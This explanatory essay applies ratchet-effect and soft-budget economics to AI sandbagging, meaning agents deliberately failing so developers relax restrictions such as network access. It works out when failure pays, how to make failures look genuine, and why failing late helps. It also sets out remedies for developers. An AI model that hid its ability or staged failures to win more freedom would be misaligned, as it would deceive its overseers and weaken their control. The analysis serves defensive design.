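# Strategic underperformance when safety restrictions are relaxed after failure

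## The practice of relaxing restrictions after failure

Strategic underperformance, which AI researchers also call sandbagging, means performing below one's ability in order to influence what happens next. Developers commonly start an AI system under tight restrictions on what it may do, such as a spending cap, a short list of tools or a closed network, and loosen them when the results disappoint. This practice is mostly sensible, but it can reward the system for failing on purpose if the system's behaviour depends on how much freedom it will have later.

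A developer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to update an old program without network access. The agent tries to install a newer version of a library the program needs. The installation fails because the agent can't reach the download server, and the agent reports that it could not finish. The developer finds the blocked request in the log and allows network access. On the second run, the agent completes the update.

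The makers of coding tools plan for restrictions to be relaxed after a failure. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes an agent that starts without network access, which the user can grant on request or in the settings. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a similar product, a command that fails because the sandbox (a walled-off environment) blocked a connection may run again outside the sandbox, usually after someone approves it. Users can turn this retry off. Docker's *Troubleshooting* advises users whose agent cannot install packages to check which network requests the sandbox is blocking.

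These cases are evidence that developers relax restrictions after failures, but not that agents fail deliberately. An agent that cannot reach a server cannot download a library from it. Suppose, however, that a slightly older copy of the library was already on the machine and would have worked, and that the agent could have found it with some extra effort. The log of the failed run would look the same, and the developer would respond in the same way. A system that foresaw this response, and could pursue its own aims better with the network open, might deliberately avoid finding the older copy.

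To fail deliberately so that restrictions are relaxed, a system needs some understanding of how the developer responds to failures and enough skill to make a deliberate failure look like a real one. It must also give enough weight to what it will be allowed to do later that it would choose unrestricted network access over finishing its current task.

### Principals, agents and types

Economists have terms for this problem because ministries, regulators and employers had similar trouble with factories, utilities and workers. The principal (such as a ministry or an AI developer) sets the rules, and the agent (such as a factory manager or an AI system) acts under them.

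The principal does not know the agent's type, which is what the agent privately knows about itself, chiefly its ability and its aims. For example, a builder may know that a job will take a week while the client fears it will take a month. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. In its model, a system's type covers what the system prefers, which actions it can carry out and what it knows about the world. The paper also offers a reading of "prefers" that doesn't require an inner life, on which a system has preferences if its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising something. This reading is enough for asking whether a system benefits from failing.

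*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) gives a similar list of things an AI system may know privately, and adds that the designer can control the system's access to tools, communication channels and computing resources. The paper does not propose a separate theory for machines. Although AI systems are especially likely to combine these features, each also occurs among human agents and firms, which makes the older economics worth applying to AI.

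When able and less able agents behave alike, which economists call pooling, the principal cannot tell them apart by watching them. A coding agent that did not look for the older library hands in the same log as one that could not find it.

A relaxation rule is the rule or habit, written or not, by which a developer decides when to loosen a restriction. For example, a developer might open the network whenever the log shows a blocked download. A principal makes a commitment when it binds itself now to terms it may later want to change, as when a developer gives a colleague control of the network settings with orders to keep the network closed until the project ends.

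### Worse results, better terms

The ratchet effect is the reduction in current effort when good results lead to harder terms later. A factory that beats this year's target gets a higher one next year, so its manager has reason to produce less than the factory could. Weitzman wrote in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) that setting future targets partly by current performance is "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

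A soft budget constraint is the expectation of being rescued from losses or failures, which weakens the incentive to succeed. If the managers of a state steelworks count on the treasury to cover any deficit, they have little reason to cut costs.

Loosening restrictions after failure has something of both.

| Arrangement | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory under a ratchet | The target rises | The target stays where it was |
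| State firm with a soft budget constraint | The firm lives on its own earnings | The treasury pays |
| AI system under a rule that rewards failure | The restriction stays where it was | The restriction loosens |

In the classic ratchet, an agent that performs well faces harder terms later. A developer who relaxes restrictions after failure presents the agent with the same trade-off, because worse results now bring better terms later. A developer who checks only whether success leads to tighter restrictions will miss the problem, since success never does so under this practice.

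*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) analyses an employer and a worker who both start out not knowing how hard a job is. The employer sees output but not effort. If the worker slacks, the employer attributes the poor output to a hard job, and the worker, who knows better, can expect to benefit from the next contract. A coding agent is in the worker's position when it deliberately underperforms and the developer concludes that a restriction is too tight. But the developer may instead conclude that the system isn't capable of the task and replace it with another model, so the agent benefits from failure only as long as the developer blames the restriction.

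An AI system hiding its ability is a worse problem than a factory manager hiding capacity, because the developer loses output, as the planner does, and also relaxes restrictions on false evidence. The systems with the most to gain are plausibly the ones the developer would least like to free, because a system that shares the developer's aims gives up something it values by leaving the job undone, while a system with other aims gives up little. This tendency has exceptions, since a system devoted to the work might judge that open network access would let it do more of that work later.

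Writers on public finance also use "ratchet effect" to describe government spending that jumps in a crisis and never shrinks all the way back. This is a separate idea, because it doesn't involve anyone holding back effort to get better terms. But the two effects can occur together. If developers seldom withdraw permissions once they have granted them, a single well-timed failure is worth more because its reward lasts.

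### Failing at useful work and failing a test of dangerous abilities

People use the word "sandbagging" for two situations that need separate treatment. In the first, a developer loosens a restriction because the system failed at useful work, as with the coding agent. In the second, a developer leaves safeguards light because the system scored low on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

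Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written policies that tie a model's release to its measured capabilities and require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a capable system gains by underperforming wherever a low score gives it more access. Models can respond to such incentives. In *Propensities Please* (2026), training a model to believe that high scores would bring penalties raised the share of questions it sandbagged from 43% to 96%.

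Developers respond differently to failure at useful work than to a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. An agent that fails at useful work wastes time and money, so someone will probably investigate, and someone will also feel pressure to remove whatever seems to be in the way. A low score on a dangerous-abilities test is good news because it lets a release go ahead, and people rarely investigate good news. Laboratories also publish their policies on dangerous abilities, whereas a system would have to infer an unwritten practice of relaxing restrictions after failure from experience or from hints in its instructions. An experiment in which a model deliberately does badly on a test after learning the consequences of a high score is therefore decent evidence that models can act on expected consequences, but weaker evidence that they would guess at a developer's habits and exploit them.

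In both situations, a system benefits from hiding its ability only if a weaker test result leads to a looser cap on its actions than a stronger one would. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the developer sets this cap after testing the system's capability, and it may represent a limit on spending, tools or authority.

A model can underperform without sandbagging strategically. Researchers sometimes train a model to do badly unless a password appears in its input. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses such models but treats them as an imperfect proxy for strategic sandbagging, because their poor performance comes directly from training and need not serve any further goal. A model may also underperform because nobody has found the right way to elicit its ability. Elicitation refers to methods for getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as training it further on worked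 solutions.

### Where the idea comes from

The ratchet effect is among the earliest problems in modern incentive theory, and Bhaskar traces its prominence to work on Soviet planning in the 1950s. In the 1980s, contract theorists asked what a principal could do about it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, modelled a regulator and a firm over two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the firm's costs and uses them to revise the terms after the first period. If the firm fully reveals its efficiency in the first period, it earns no profit in the second, because the regulator then knows how little it needs. If it instead imitates a slightly less efficient firm, it gives up almost nothing in the first period and keeps some profit in the second.

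Laffont and Tirole proved that when efficiency varies continuously, no first-period scheme can get every type of firm to reveal itself. When the regulator is only a little uncertain about the firm, the best available scheme involves a great deal of pooling. A regulator could avoid the ratchet by committing to ignore in the second period what it learned in the first. They thought such commitment was often impossible, since one administration cannot bind the next and nobody can write a contract for every contingency. They also thought the problem extended beyond regulation, and cited a colleague's account of garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory to avoid looking too productive.

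In AI safety, starting small appeared as a proposal in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018). Turner suggested giving a system a small impact budget, a number that limits how much it may change its surroundings while doing its task, and raising the number slowly until the system becomes useful. A small budget might be enough to make a few paperclips but too little to build a factory. Turner expected a system to do its best with a small budget, reasoning that systems with different budgets would not cooperate with one another. The proposal depends heavily on that expectation, because the budget keeps growing while the system stays useless, so a system could get a larger budget by underperforming.

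### The decisions a developer faces

A developer who wants the benefits of starting small has six decisions to make. Their order matters because an early answer can make some later work unnecessary.

1. Find what failure pays. The developer writes down the relaxation rule as people actually follow it, and compares what the system may do after a failed run with what it may do after a successful one. If there is no difference, a system has nothing to gain by failing.
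2. Check whether the system would respond. A gap in the terms matters only if the system can foresee it and its choices depend on it.
3. Set the starting restriction and the size of each step. Too tight a start produces many honest failures, and each of them is an occasion for loosening, among which a deliberate failure would be hard to spot.
4. Choose what earns freedom. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can conceal an ability but cannot counterfeit one, which favours loosening after a demonstration over loosening after a disappointment. A demonstration of ability is still no demonstration of good aims.
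5. Commit to the rule. Keeping the network closed is easy to promise before the first run and hard to stick to when a deadline is near and the agent is stuck.
6. Handle an actual failure. Some tasks fail because the restriction really is too tight, and a developer who never loosens anything will lose them. In the case of the coding agent, the developer could have another model, or a person, attempt the same update with the network closed. If either one finds the older library, the task was possible all along, and opening the network would reward a failure that the restriction did not force.

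## Calculating whether failure pays

To calculate whether a system benefits from failing on purpose, a developer can compare the total value it gets from doing so with the total it gets from finishing the task. For the coding agent with no network access, finishing the update is worth u. The developer might open the network even after a success, with probability qS. Open access would be worth D to the agent, but only on later runs, so D is weighted by δ, which is 0 for an agent that ignores the future and 1 for an agent that cares about later runs as much as the present one. The total value of success is then u + δ·qS·D.

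An agent that fails on purpose gives up u, and the probability that the developer opens the network becomes qF. With probability m the developer discovers that the failure was deliberate, and the agent loses K, perhaps because another model takes its place. Deliberate failure is worth δ·qF·D − mK. It beats success when

δ(qF − qS)D > u + mK

The left side is what the agent gains later by failing, and the right side is what it loses by failing. If δ is zero, failing is never worthwhile for the agent.

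The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let u, the value of finishing this one task, be 1, so that the other values are measured relative to it. Let δ be 0.9, qF 0.6, qS 0.1, D 4 and mK 0.2. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8 and the right side is 1.2, so the agent does better to fail. If the developer becomes harder to persuade and qF drops to 0.3, the left side falls to 0.72 and the agent does better to finish the update. If the developer is equally likely to open the network after a success and after a failure, the left side is zero.

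Each remedy changes one of the terms. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held fixed, to make failure no longer advantageous in this example.

| Term | Value in the example | Failure stops paying | How a developer might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, gain from succeeding now | 1 | above 1.6 | Train the system to value finished work more |
| qF, chance of relaxation after failure | 0.6 | below 0.43 | Loosen less readily after failures |
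| qS, chance of relaxation after success | 0.1 | above 0.27 | Loosen more often after successes |
| D, value of the looser terms | 4 | below 2.67 | Loosen in smaller steps, or for a limited time |
| δ, weight on the future | 0.9 | below 0.6 | Give the system less stake in later runs |
| mK, expected loss from being caught | 0.2 | above 0.8 | Investigate more failures, or respond more severely |

Unlike the other remedies, closing the gap between qF and qS works even if the developer has misjudged everything else. A developer can only guess at u and D, because they depend on the system's aims. A relaxation rule that is safe for a system that values the task highly may therefore be unsafe for one that doesn't. In the example, a gap of six percentage points between qF and qS is enough to make deliberate failure worthwhile for a system that places no value on the task (u = 0), whereas a system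 with a u of 1 needs a gap of more than 33 points.

The developer can estimate qF and qS from its own records, but an average over all failures can be misleading. Suppose the developer loosens a restriction after 20% of all failed runs, but after 80% of those whose logs contain a blocked download. An agent that fails on purpose can choose how to fail, so the test should use 80% for qF. The left side is then 2.52, compared with 0.36 using the average.

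D depends heavily on how long the relaxation lasts. If the looser terms are worth 0.4 per run and are permanent, a discount factor of 0.9 per run gives the D of 4 in the example. If the developer closes the network again after one run, D is only 0.4 and the left side falls to 0.18.

The test also assumes that the agent would certainly succeed if it tried. On a harder task, an honest attempt often fails, which gives the agent the same chance of looser terms without any wrongdoing. If the chance of success is p and the developer never mistakes an honest failure for a deliberate one, mK in the comparison becomes mK/p. In the example, a p of one half raises the right side to 1.4, and a p of 0.2 raises it to 2, at which point the agent does better to try. Deliberate failure is therefore most tempting on tasks that the agent is nearly sure it can do. Difficulty no longer discourages deliberate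 failure if the developer punishes honest failures as often as deliberate ones, because an agent that tries and fails then runs the same risk of punishment.

### A target that follows the result

A Soviet factory manager usually had to decide how far below capacity to produce, rather than simply whether to succeed or fail. Weitzman's 1980 paper treats this as a problem over many periods, in which the planner sets each new target by a feedback rule.

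Under a simple rule of this kind, the manager earns a bonus b for each unit of output above the target. If this year's output beats the target, next year's target rises by a share λ of the surplus. If the manager produces one extra unit this year and keeps later output as planned, this year's bonus goes up by b. Next year's target is then λ higher than it would have been, which costs the manager bλ. The higher target also reduces next year's surplus by λ, so the target is only λ(1 − λ) higher the year after, then λ(1 − λ)² higher the year after that, and so on.

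With a λ of 0.5, the later targets rise by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Over all future years, the increases add up to exactly one unit for any λ above zero and up to one. The planner eventually takes back the whole bonus, so the manager gains only by having the money sooner.

How much that is worth depends on the discount rate r. The discounted losses form a series in which each term is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before, and their sum is bλ/(λ + r). Subtracting this from b leaves

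b/(1 + λ/r)

With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the manager keeps one sixth of the bonus. If the planner offers 60 roubles (an invented figure) for an extra unit, the manager will stop as soon as another unit takes more than 10 roubles' worth of effort. A planner who has fixed the revision rule in advance could restore the full 60-rouble incentive by offering 360 roubles.

Patience makes the problem worse. As r falls towards zero, an early payment has little advantage over a late one, so the manager keeps almost none of the bonus. Less frequent revision helps for the same reason. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) described a reform under which planners were supposed to fix each year's terms at the start of a five-year plan, and judged that the longer lag made holding back output considerably less attractive. In the formula, moving from yearly to five-yearly revision raises the discount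 rate per revision from 0.1 to about 0.61, and the manager's share of the bonus from 17% to about 55%. A developer who reviews an agent's permissions every quarter instead of after every run would apply the same remedy.

Under this rule an extra unit is always worth at least a little, so the manager slackens but has no reason to throw away output that cost nothing to make. Outright failure becomes attractive when terms or rewards change in jumps. Weitzman remarked that if targets are set too high, the ratchet "may tempt enterprises to fail badly". A factory that cannot reach its target has already lost the reward for reaching it, so u in the test above is close to zero, while a bad miss may still lower next year's target. Restrictions on AI systems often change in jumps too, since network access is either open or closed. An agent that can barely finish its task under a tight restriction has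 as little to lose by failing as the factory does.

The 1976 article also distinguishes holding back output from the simpler trick of pleading low capacity before the target is set. The coding agent could do the latter by reporting at the start that the update requires network access. It could lose less this way than by failing, because if the developer believes the report, the agent gets the open network and still finishes the task. However, a failed run is better evidence than a bare assertion, and the developer may refuse to open the network until a run has failed.

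More detailed models of the standard Soviet bonus, which combined a fixed sum for reaching the target with a further reward for exceeding it, found exceptions to the rule that a ratchet lowers output. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton found that managers under this scheme would typically, but not always, stay below capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues likewise concluded in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* that managers understate capacity only under certain conditions. The fixed sum makes u large for a factory that can just reach its target, because falling slightly short forfeits all of it. Whether a ratchet leads to underperformance therefore depends on the current reward for success as well as on how the terms change afterwards.

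### A planner who makes no promises

The formula for the manager's bonus assumes that the revision rule is fixed in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners mostly do not commit to a rule. Planners instead infer what they can about the factory from this year's output, then set whatever terms now seem best. Developers who decide after each disappointing run whether to loosen a restriction do much the same.

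The model has one firm and two periods. The firm is either able or weak, and an able firm produces the same good at lower cost. The planner knows the probability of each type but not which type the firm is, and offers the firm a bonus for each unit of output above a quota. Each dollar paid to the firm costs society more than a dollar, for example because the taxes that raise it distort the economy, so the planner wants output without leaving the firm more profit than necessary.

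A planner who knew whether the firm was able or weak would set the quota so that the firm just broke even. Without that knowledge, the planner has to set a quota that a weak firm can accept, and an able firm facing the same quota makes a profit. The planner limits this profit by trimming the bonus, which also reduces output. If the firm is probably weak, the planner has little reason to give up output to save on payments to an able firm, so the bonus stays high, and a firm that is in fact able makes a large profit. Freixas and colleagues proved that the able firm's profit rises steadily as the planner becomes more confident that the firm is weak, which is why an able firm wants to look weak.

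This example of the trade-off again uses illustrative numbers. Suppose that producing y units costs a weak firm y²/2 and an able firm y²/4. Each unit of output is worth 2 to society, and each unit of money paid to the firm wastes another unit through taxation. An able firm then makes a one-period profit of 0 if the planner knows it is able, 0.37 if the planner thinks the two types are equally likely, and 0.50 if the planner is sure it is weak.

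In the first period, a weak firm simply produces what suits it, because it will only break even in the second period whatever the planner believes. An able firm can do the same and reveal itself, or it can copy the weak firm's output. Any other output would give it away and earn it less. Copying has a cost, C, which is the first-period profit the able firm gives up by producing too little. What happens next depends on how C compares with the later profit, discounted by δ:

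- If C is no more than the discounted profit the firm would make with the planner's beliefs unchanged, an able firm always hides.
- If C is at least the discounted profit it would make with the planner convinced that it is weak, an able firm always reveals itself.
- If C lies between the two amounts, an able firm hides some of the time.

The middle case arises because the reward for hiding depends on how often able firms hide. If they always hide, the planner learns nothing from low output and offers only the terms based on the original odds. If they never hide, the planner takes low output as proof of weakness, so a single able firm that did hide would get the best terms available. At some frequency between these extremes, an able firm gains equally from hiding and not hiding.

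This directly affects qF, which the basic test treats as a fixed number. The chance that a developer loosens a restriction after a failure depends partly on how often the developer thinks systems fail on purpose. qF is highest for the first system to fail on purpose, when the developer has never encountered a deliberate failure and so takes every failed run at face value. As the developer grows more suspicious, qF falls for honest failures as well as deliberate ones.

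### What it costs to learn the truth

A planner can induce an able firm to reveal itself by raising the first-period bonus, because the firm then gives up more by copying a weak one. With the numbers above and a δ of 0.9, the best bonus for a single period would be 0.86. At that level the able firm gives up 0.18 by hiding and gains 0.33, so it hides. It stops hiding altogether only when the bonus reaches 1.34.

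The next table compares the planner's options in this invented example. The last column gives society's net gain over both periods, which is the value of the output minus both the cost of producing it and the waste from paying for it.

| First-period terms | What an able firm does | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.86, terms revised freely afterwards | Hides | 2.23 |
| Bonus of 1.14 | Hides | 2.30 |
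| Bonus of about 1.2 | Hides some of the time | 2.37 |
| Bonus of 1.34 | Reveals itself | 2.22 |
| Terms that a weak firm cannot accept | Reveals itself | 2.13 |
| Bonus of 0.86, with a binding promise of the same terms next period | Produces what suits it | 2.44 |

Here the planner does better by tolerating some hiding than by inducing full revelation. Full revelation would require paying more for the information in the first period than the planner could gain by using it in the second. The planner does best by promising not to use the information at all, because a good year then can't hurt an able firm later. Without that promise, the same bonus yields 2.23 instead of 2.44, entirely because the able firm anticipates what the planner will do.

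The options would rank differently with other numbers. Freixas and colleagues showed that if the firm cares little enough about the future, the ordinary one-period bonus is enough to make an able firm reveal itself. When a higher bonus makes an able firm lose more by hiding its ability, they proved that the best first-period bonus is never below the one-period bonus. They also found cases in which the planner should shut the weak firm out of the first period, even though the planner would want both types to produce if there were only one period. An able firm can then pass as weak only by producing nothing, and it loses more that way than by producing a little less.

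A developer might drop any model that fails its first task under the tight restriction, which is the AI counterpart of shutting out the weak. This removes the reward for failing, but it also discards every model that tried honestly and could not do the task, including some that would have been useful with slightly more freedom.

Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner can never do worse by being able to commit, since it could always promise to do what it would have done without commitment. Besides the difficulty of binding a successor, they suggested that planners may not commit because some don't see the benefit and because long-term plans for many firms are expensive to draw up. A planner may also expect to learn about a firm from sources other than its output, and a binding plan would have to say in advance how each discovery would change the terms. All of these reasons could apply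 to a developer, and the last is especially strong when new models and safety findings arrive every few months.

### Why more types mean more hiding

With only two types of firm, the planner can make it costly for an able firm to pass as a weak one, because the able firm would have to behave very differently from usual. When efficiency varies continuously, as in Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation, every firm can imitate one of nearly equal efficiency at little cost.

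Suppose each unit of effort lowers a firm's costs by one unit, the firm would give up e²/2 to avoid effort e, and the regulator pays it one unit of money for each unit of cost it saves. The firm will choose an effort of 1. To pass as a firm that is 0.1 less efficient, it reduces its effort by 0.1. It receives less payment but also does less work, so its net loss is only 0.005. In the second period, the regulator sets terms under which the less efficient firm would just break even. The more efficient firm can meet them with 0.1 less effort, this time without losing any payment, which is worth about 0.086 after applying a discount factor of 0.9. The gain is seventeen times the loss. If the firm instead passes as one only 0.01 less efficient, the gain is about 180 times the loss, because the loss shrinks with the square of the efficiency gap while the gain shrinks in proportion to it.

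An extra payment large enough to make the more efficient firm reveal itself would also lead its less efficient neighbour to imitate it. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the payment would have to be at least 0.08 to outweigh what the efficient firm gains by hiding. The neighbour could earn the same payment by working slightly too hard for one period, at a net loss of only 0.005, and then quit before the terms got harder. This conflict underlies Laffont and Tirole's proof that no scheme can separate all the types.

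A regulator can still sort firms into broad groups by demanding very different costs from each group. For effort costs of the kind used here, the paper shows that the cost levels of any two groups must lie at least δ apart. With a δ of 0.9, that gap is nearly as large as the whole saving of 1 that an efficient regulator would ask for. If the firms differ only slightly, it makes little sense to impose such different demands just to tell them apart. The best scheme under slight uncertainty therefore involves a lot of pooling, and a regulator limited to simple schemes would set one cost target for everyone.

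Under a single target, the more efficient firms hold back and the less efficient ones work hard to keep up. In one version of the model, where efficiency is spread evenly over a small range, average effort in the first period is the same as under full commitment. A regulator who looked only at average performance would not notice that the most capable firms were holding back. A developer who judges a group of AI systems by their average score could miss the same problem.

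Laffont and Tirole found that separation also fails when there is a large but finite number of types rather than a continuous range, provided the regulator keeps costs within fixed limits. If a firm's efficiency changes very slightly between periods, separation may be possible, but one common target still serves the regulator better. A longer relationship does not necessarily lead people to reveal their type either. In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm and a worker can deal with each other for an unlimited number of periods. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the firm offers terms under which both types of worker behave alike.

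### What carries over to AI systems

These models fit AI development well because the agent's ability is hidden and the principal tends to revise the terms after seeing results. Bhaskar's model of a worker in an unfamiliar job suggests that an AI system need not even know its own ability at the outset.

The comparison with a planner is weaker on money, because a planner gets an able firm to reveal its ability mainly by offering a higher bonus, and a developer has no obvious equivalent for a system already in use. Training can make a system value finished work more, but that sets u before the first run, and the developer cannot easily adjust it from task to task. The developer can offer more freedom by loosening restrictions after success, which raises qS. This carries a different kind of risk, because a system given too much freedom may do harm with it, whereas too large a bonus for an able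 firm costs the treasury money.

The case for widespread pooling also depends on effort being unpleasant. A firm that eases off slightly loses almost nothing, because avoiding the work nearly makes up for the lost payment. An AI system may have no such offset. If it values finished work and does not mind doing it, nothing makes up for the work it leaves undone, so the loss from passing as a slightly weaker system is no longer negligible. If it is indifferent to the work, underperforming has no downside except the risk of being caught. The models of regulated firms are therefore more useful for explaining why a system might hide its ability than for predicting how many systems would.

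In Laffont and Tirole's model, the freedom to quit lets a less efficient firm take a generous first payment and leave. They report that the economists Baron and Besanko found that separation became possible once the firm had committed itself to stay and the regulator to treat it fairly. Bhaskar found something similar for employment. An employer who ties pay more steeply to results to discourage slacking gives the worker a reason to overwork in the first period, because the worker can always leave if the employer concludes that the job is easy. The problem disappears if both sides can sign a binding long-term contract. An AI system normally cannot resign, but this may not make a developer's task much easier than a regulator's, because a system that loses little by failing can fail at every later task, which may serve it almost as well as resigning.

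Competition between employers protects good performers. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval observed substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments with a single employer, but almost none when employers had to compete for workers. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, attribute the government's failure to keep its promises to managers to the fact that it is their only employer. In their model, a reasonably large private sector makes those promises credible, because managers who have built a good reputation can leave for private firms. An AI system has no second developer to go to if the first breaks a promise, so its position is much like that of a manager who can work only for the state.

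## What happened in planned economies, regulated firms and workplaces

The longest real trial of the ratchet took place in Soviet factories, where for decades a single employer revised managers' targets based on their results. Planners usually set a factory's next target by adding something to its last output, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, describes the added amount as arbitrary.

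According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Ratchet Effect*, managers earned a bonus of 40 to 60% of monthly salary for reaching the target, and more for beating it. Suppose a factory can make 115 units a year, its target is 100, and planners set each new target 3% above the previous year's output. A manager who makes 115 units in the first year gets a target of about 118 for the next and misses it. One who produces exactly the target every year earns five annual bonuses before the target passes 115. Managers therefore had good reason to hide capacity, argue for a low initial target, and exceed targets only slightly, if at all.

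Planners kept to the rule of starting from last year's figure partly because they knew so little. One official who distributed supplies explained, "we do this on the basis of feel; there is no explanation". The rule also reduced arguments. When Soviet factories began making motor vehicles in 1932, planners could meet only 15% of orders, but they met half by the end of 1934 and almost 90% by early 1937. Gregory and Harrison doubt that growing supply alone explains this. Users had learned that this year's share would start from last year's, so they stopped asking for much more. But a bad initial allocation tended to last.

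### Interviews, archives and hidden capacity

For a long time, outsiders knew about this behaviour mainly from the Soviet press and from people who had left. Joseph Berliner, an American economist, drew on interviews with emigres for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They described managers who hoarded plant capacity, labour and stocks, rushed to meet quotas at the end of each period, and relied on personal connections for supplies. The people available for interview after the Second World War were not a random sample of Soviet citizens. They included army deserters, forced labourers from German factories, and collaborators who had retreated with the German army, and many had reason to think badly of the system.

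The Soviet state and party archives opened in the early 1990s. Berliner (2001), in *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, judged that the country they revealed was "perfectly recognizable" to people who had studied it from outside. He thought the archives added least to what was known about enterprises, where party inspectors had recorded the same falsified reports and bribery that earlier researchers had found. Berliner was partly assessing his own earlier research, but Markevich and Gregory (2003) reached a similar conclusion in *Soviet Planning Archives*. They examined the 1930s files of the ministries of heavy and light industry and of the administration that ran most metal production. They found general support for the older literature, including its claim that enterprises "gamed" their superiors.

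The metals files for 1937 contain examples of this bargaining. In February, the Komintern plant asked for lower targets because it needed to renovate. In April, the Ordzhonikidze factory asked for a 90-ton cut to its pig-iron target, citing an accident at one blast furnace and reduced capacity at another. The Petrovsky factory wanted to produce less because of delayed repairs, but in August the metals administration refused and told it to postpone the repair and make more sheet iron. Any of these reasons may have been true, but an official in Moscow could not easily tell whether they were.

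Enterprises exaggerated what they needed as well as understating what they could make. The minister of heavy industry asked how his enterprises could receive half the supplies they had requested and still meet their production plans in full. An official who had gone through the reports replied that they had reached 102% of the plan with only 40% of the supplies. The year before, they had reached 103%, again with 40%. This is strong evidence that enterprises padded their requests, but weaker evidence that they held back output, since a factory that asked for too much steel may still have been producing all it could.

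The archives therefore confirm that managers misled their superiors, but they are weaker evidence of how much production was lost as a result. A letter about a broken furnace shows what the manager wanted planners to believe, but not how much the factory could actually produce. The evidence also comes mainly from the years before Stalin's death in 1953, because Russia has been slower to open later files.

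The archives also show that planners often changed targets partway through the period they covered, so the process was less orderly than the simple ratchet implies. Researchers searching ministry files have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The rest bore labels such as "draft" or "preliminary". Halfway through the second quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised one factory's target for marketed output by 30%. The minister of the aviation industry complained in 1946, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Superiors also ordered factories to make up for shortfalls elsewhere, and would naturally choose those that seemed to have spare capacity.

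Such frequent changes weaken the incentive further. In Weitzman's ratchet formula, with the same illustrative numbers as before, the manager keeps 17% of the bonus for an extra unit under yearly revision and about 5% under quarterly revision.

Ministries behaved much like the factories they supervised. They often proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning commission, while quietly imposing tougher ones on their own enterprises. They also withheld information from Gosplan on grounds of national security. A ministry could therefore deceive Gosplan while its own factories deceived it. In Stalin's time, the usual responses to poor results were pressure and punishment. A bonus reform in the 1970s tried to increase the reward for setting honest targets.

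### Refusing excuses and punishing failure

One way to keep people from benefiting from failure is to refuse to relax any requirements. The minister of heavy industry told his managers that he would not listen to complaints about undelivered materials, because a good manager knew how to organise things and get results. They responded by bartering with other factories, paying more than the legal price, or using contacts when the official supply system failed to deliver.

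Stalin's government tolerated much of this trade because the plan depended on it. But managers could also use the same networks for private gain, and a manager caught making an illegal deal could always say it was for the plan. Superiors had trouble telling which deals really were. A developer who keeps a restriction in place and accepts no excuses could create a similar problem. The coding agent might look for the older library on its own machine, as the developer would want, or it might look for a way onto the network that nobody had thought to block.

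Punishment worked poorly too, because officials could see poor results more easily than poor effort. A law of June 1940 made 20 minutes' unauthorised absence, or idling on the job, a criminal offence punishable by up to six months of corrective labour at one's own workplace with a 25% pay cut. Gregory and Harrison note that when a commuter bus broke down, many blameless workers could become criminals. Many guilty workers also escaped punishment. Records from eight ministries in 1947 show almost a third of a million cases of workers deserting their jobs but fewer than 55,000 convictions, or about 16%.

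Both errors weaken the incentive to work, because people have little reason to try if they expect to go unpunished or expect punishment however hard they work. Soviet workers and managers also responded to the threat of punishment by covering for one another. Managers overlooked lateness to keep their workers' goodwill, and rural police and courts sheltered young people who had run away from factories. This raised the odds of escaping punishment and diverted effort from production. Gregory and Harrison conclude that the government was wrong in its initial belief that harsher penalties were a cheaper way to get results than better rewards.

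These laws dealt mostly with absence and quitting, which are easier to observe than a factory's hidden capacity or an AI system's reasons for failing. If officials convicted only one deserter in six, they were unlikely to have done better at identifying managers who secretly produced 5% less than they could.

### Rescue after failure

The soft budget constraint is a closer parallel to relaxing restrictions after failure than the ratchet is, because a bad result improves the agent's terms. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, introduced the idea in 1980 to explain why socialist economies were always short of goods. The state protected its enterprises from failure, so they took all the steel, fuel and labour they could get, and the resulting shortages eventually reached the shops.

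Gregory and Harrison find that the archival evidence broadly supports Kornai. In the mid-1920s, the trusts that ran Soviet industry were already moving money from profitable enterprises to loss-making ones. During the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, the practice spread to industry and investment as a whole. Attempts to impose financial discipline by law did not last. The government wanted to direct resources wherever its industrial and military plans required, and it accepted that enterprises would stop believing its threats to let them fail.

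A principal may rescue a failing project even without feeling paternal towards it. The economists Dewatripont and Maskin traced soft budgets to money already spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finished project would be worth 8. The planner approves it expecting a cost of 7, but after spending the 7 learns that it needs another 5. A planner who had known the full cost of 12 would never have started. But the first 7 is gone, so it now makes sense to pay 5 for something worth 8. A manager who foresees this can understate the cost at the beginning and count on getting the extra money later.

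Soviet military research followed this pattern. The authorities paid for long projects in instalments and kept funding some they would have rejected had they known the full cost. They refinanced failures such as work on steam-powered bombers. A developer faces the same choice when an agent gets stuck halfway through a large job. Allowing network access may be the easiest way to save the work already done, even if the developer would have refused it at the start. An agent that wanted network access would therefore do better to fail late in the job than early.

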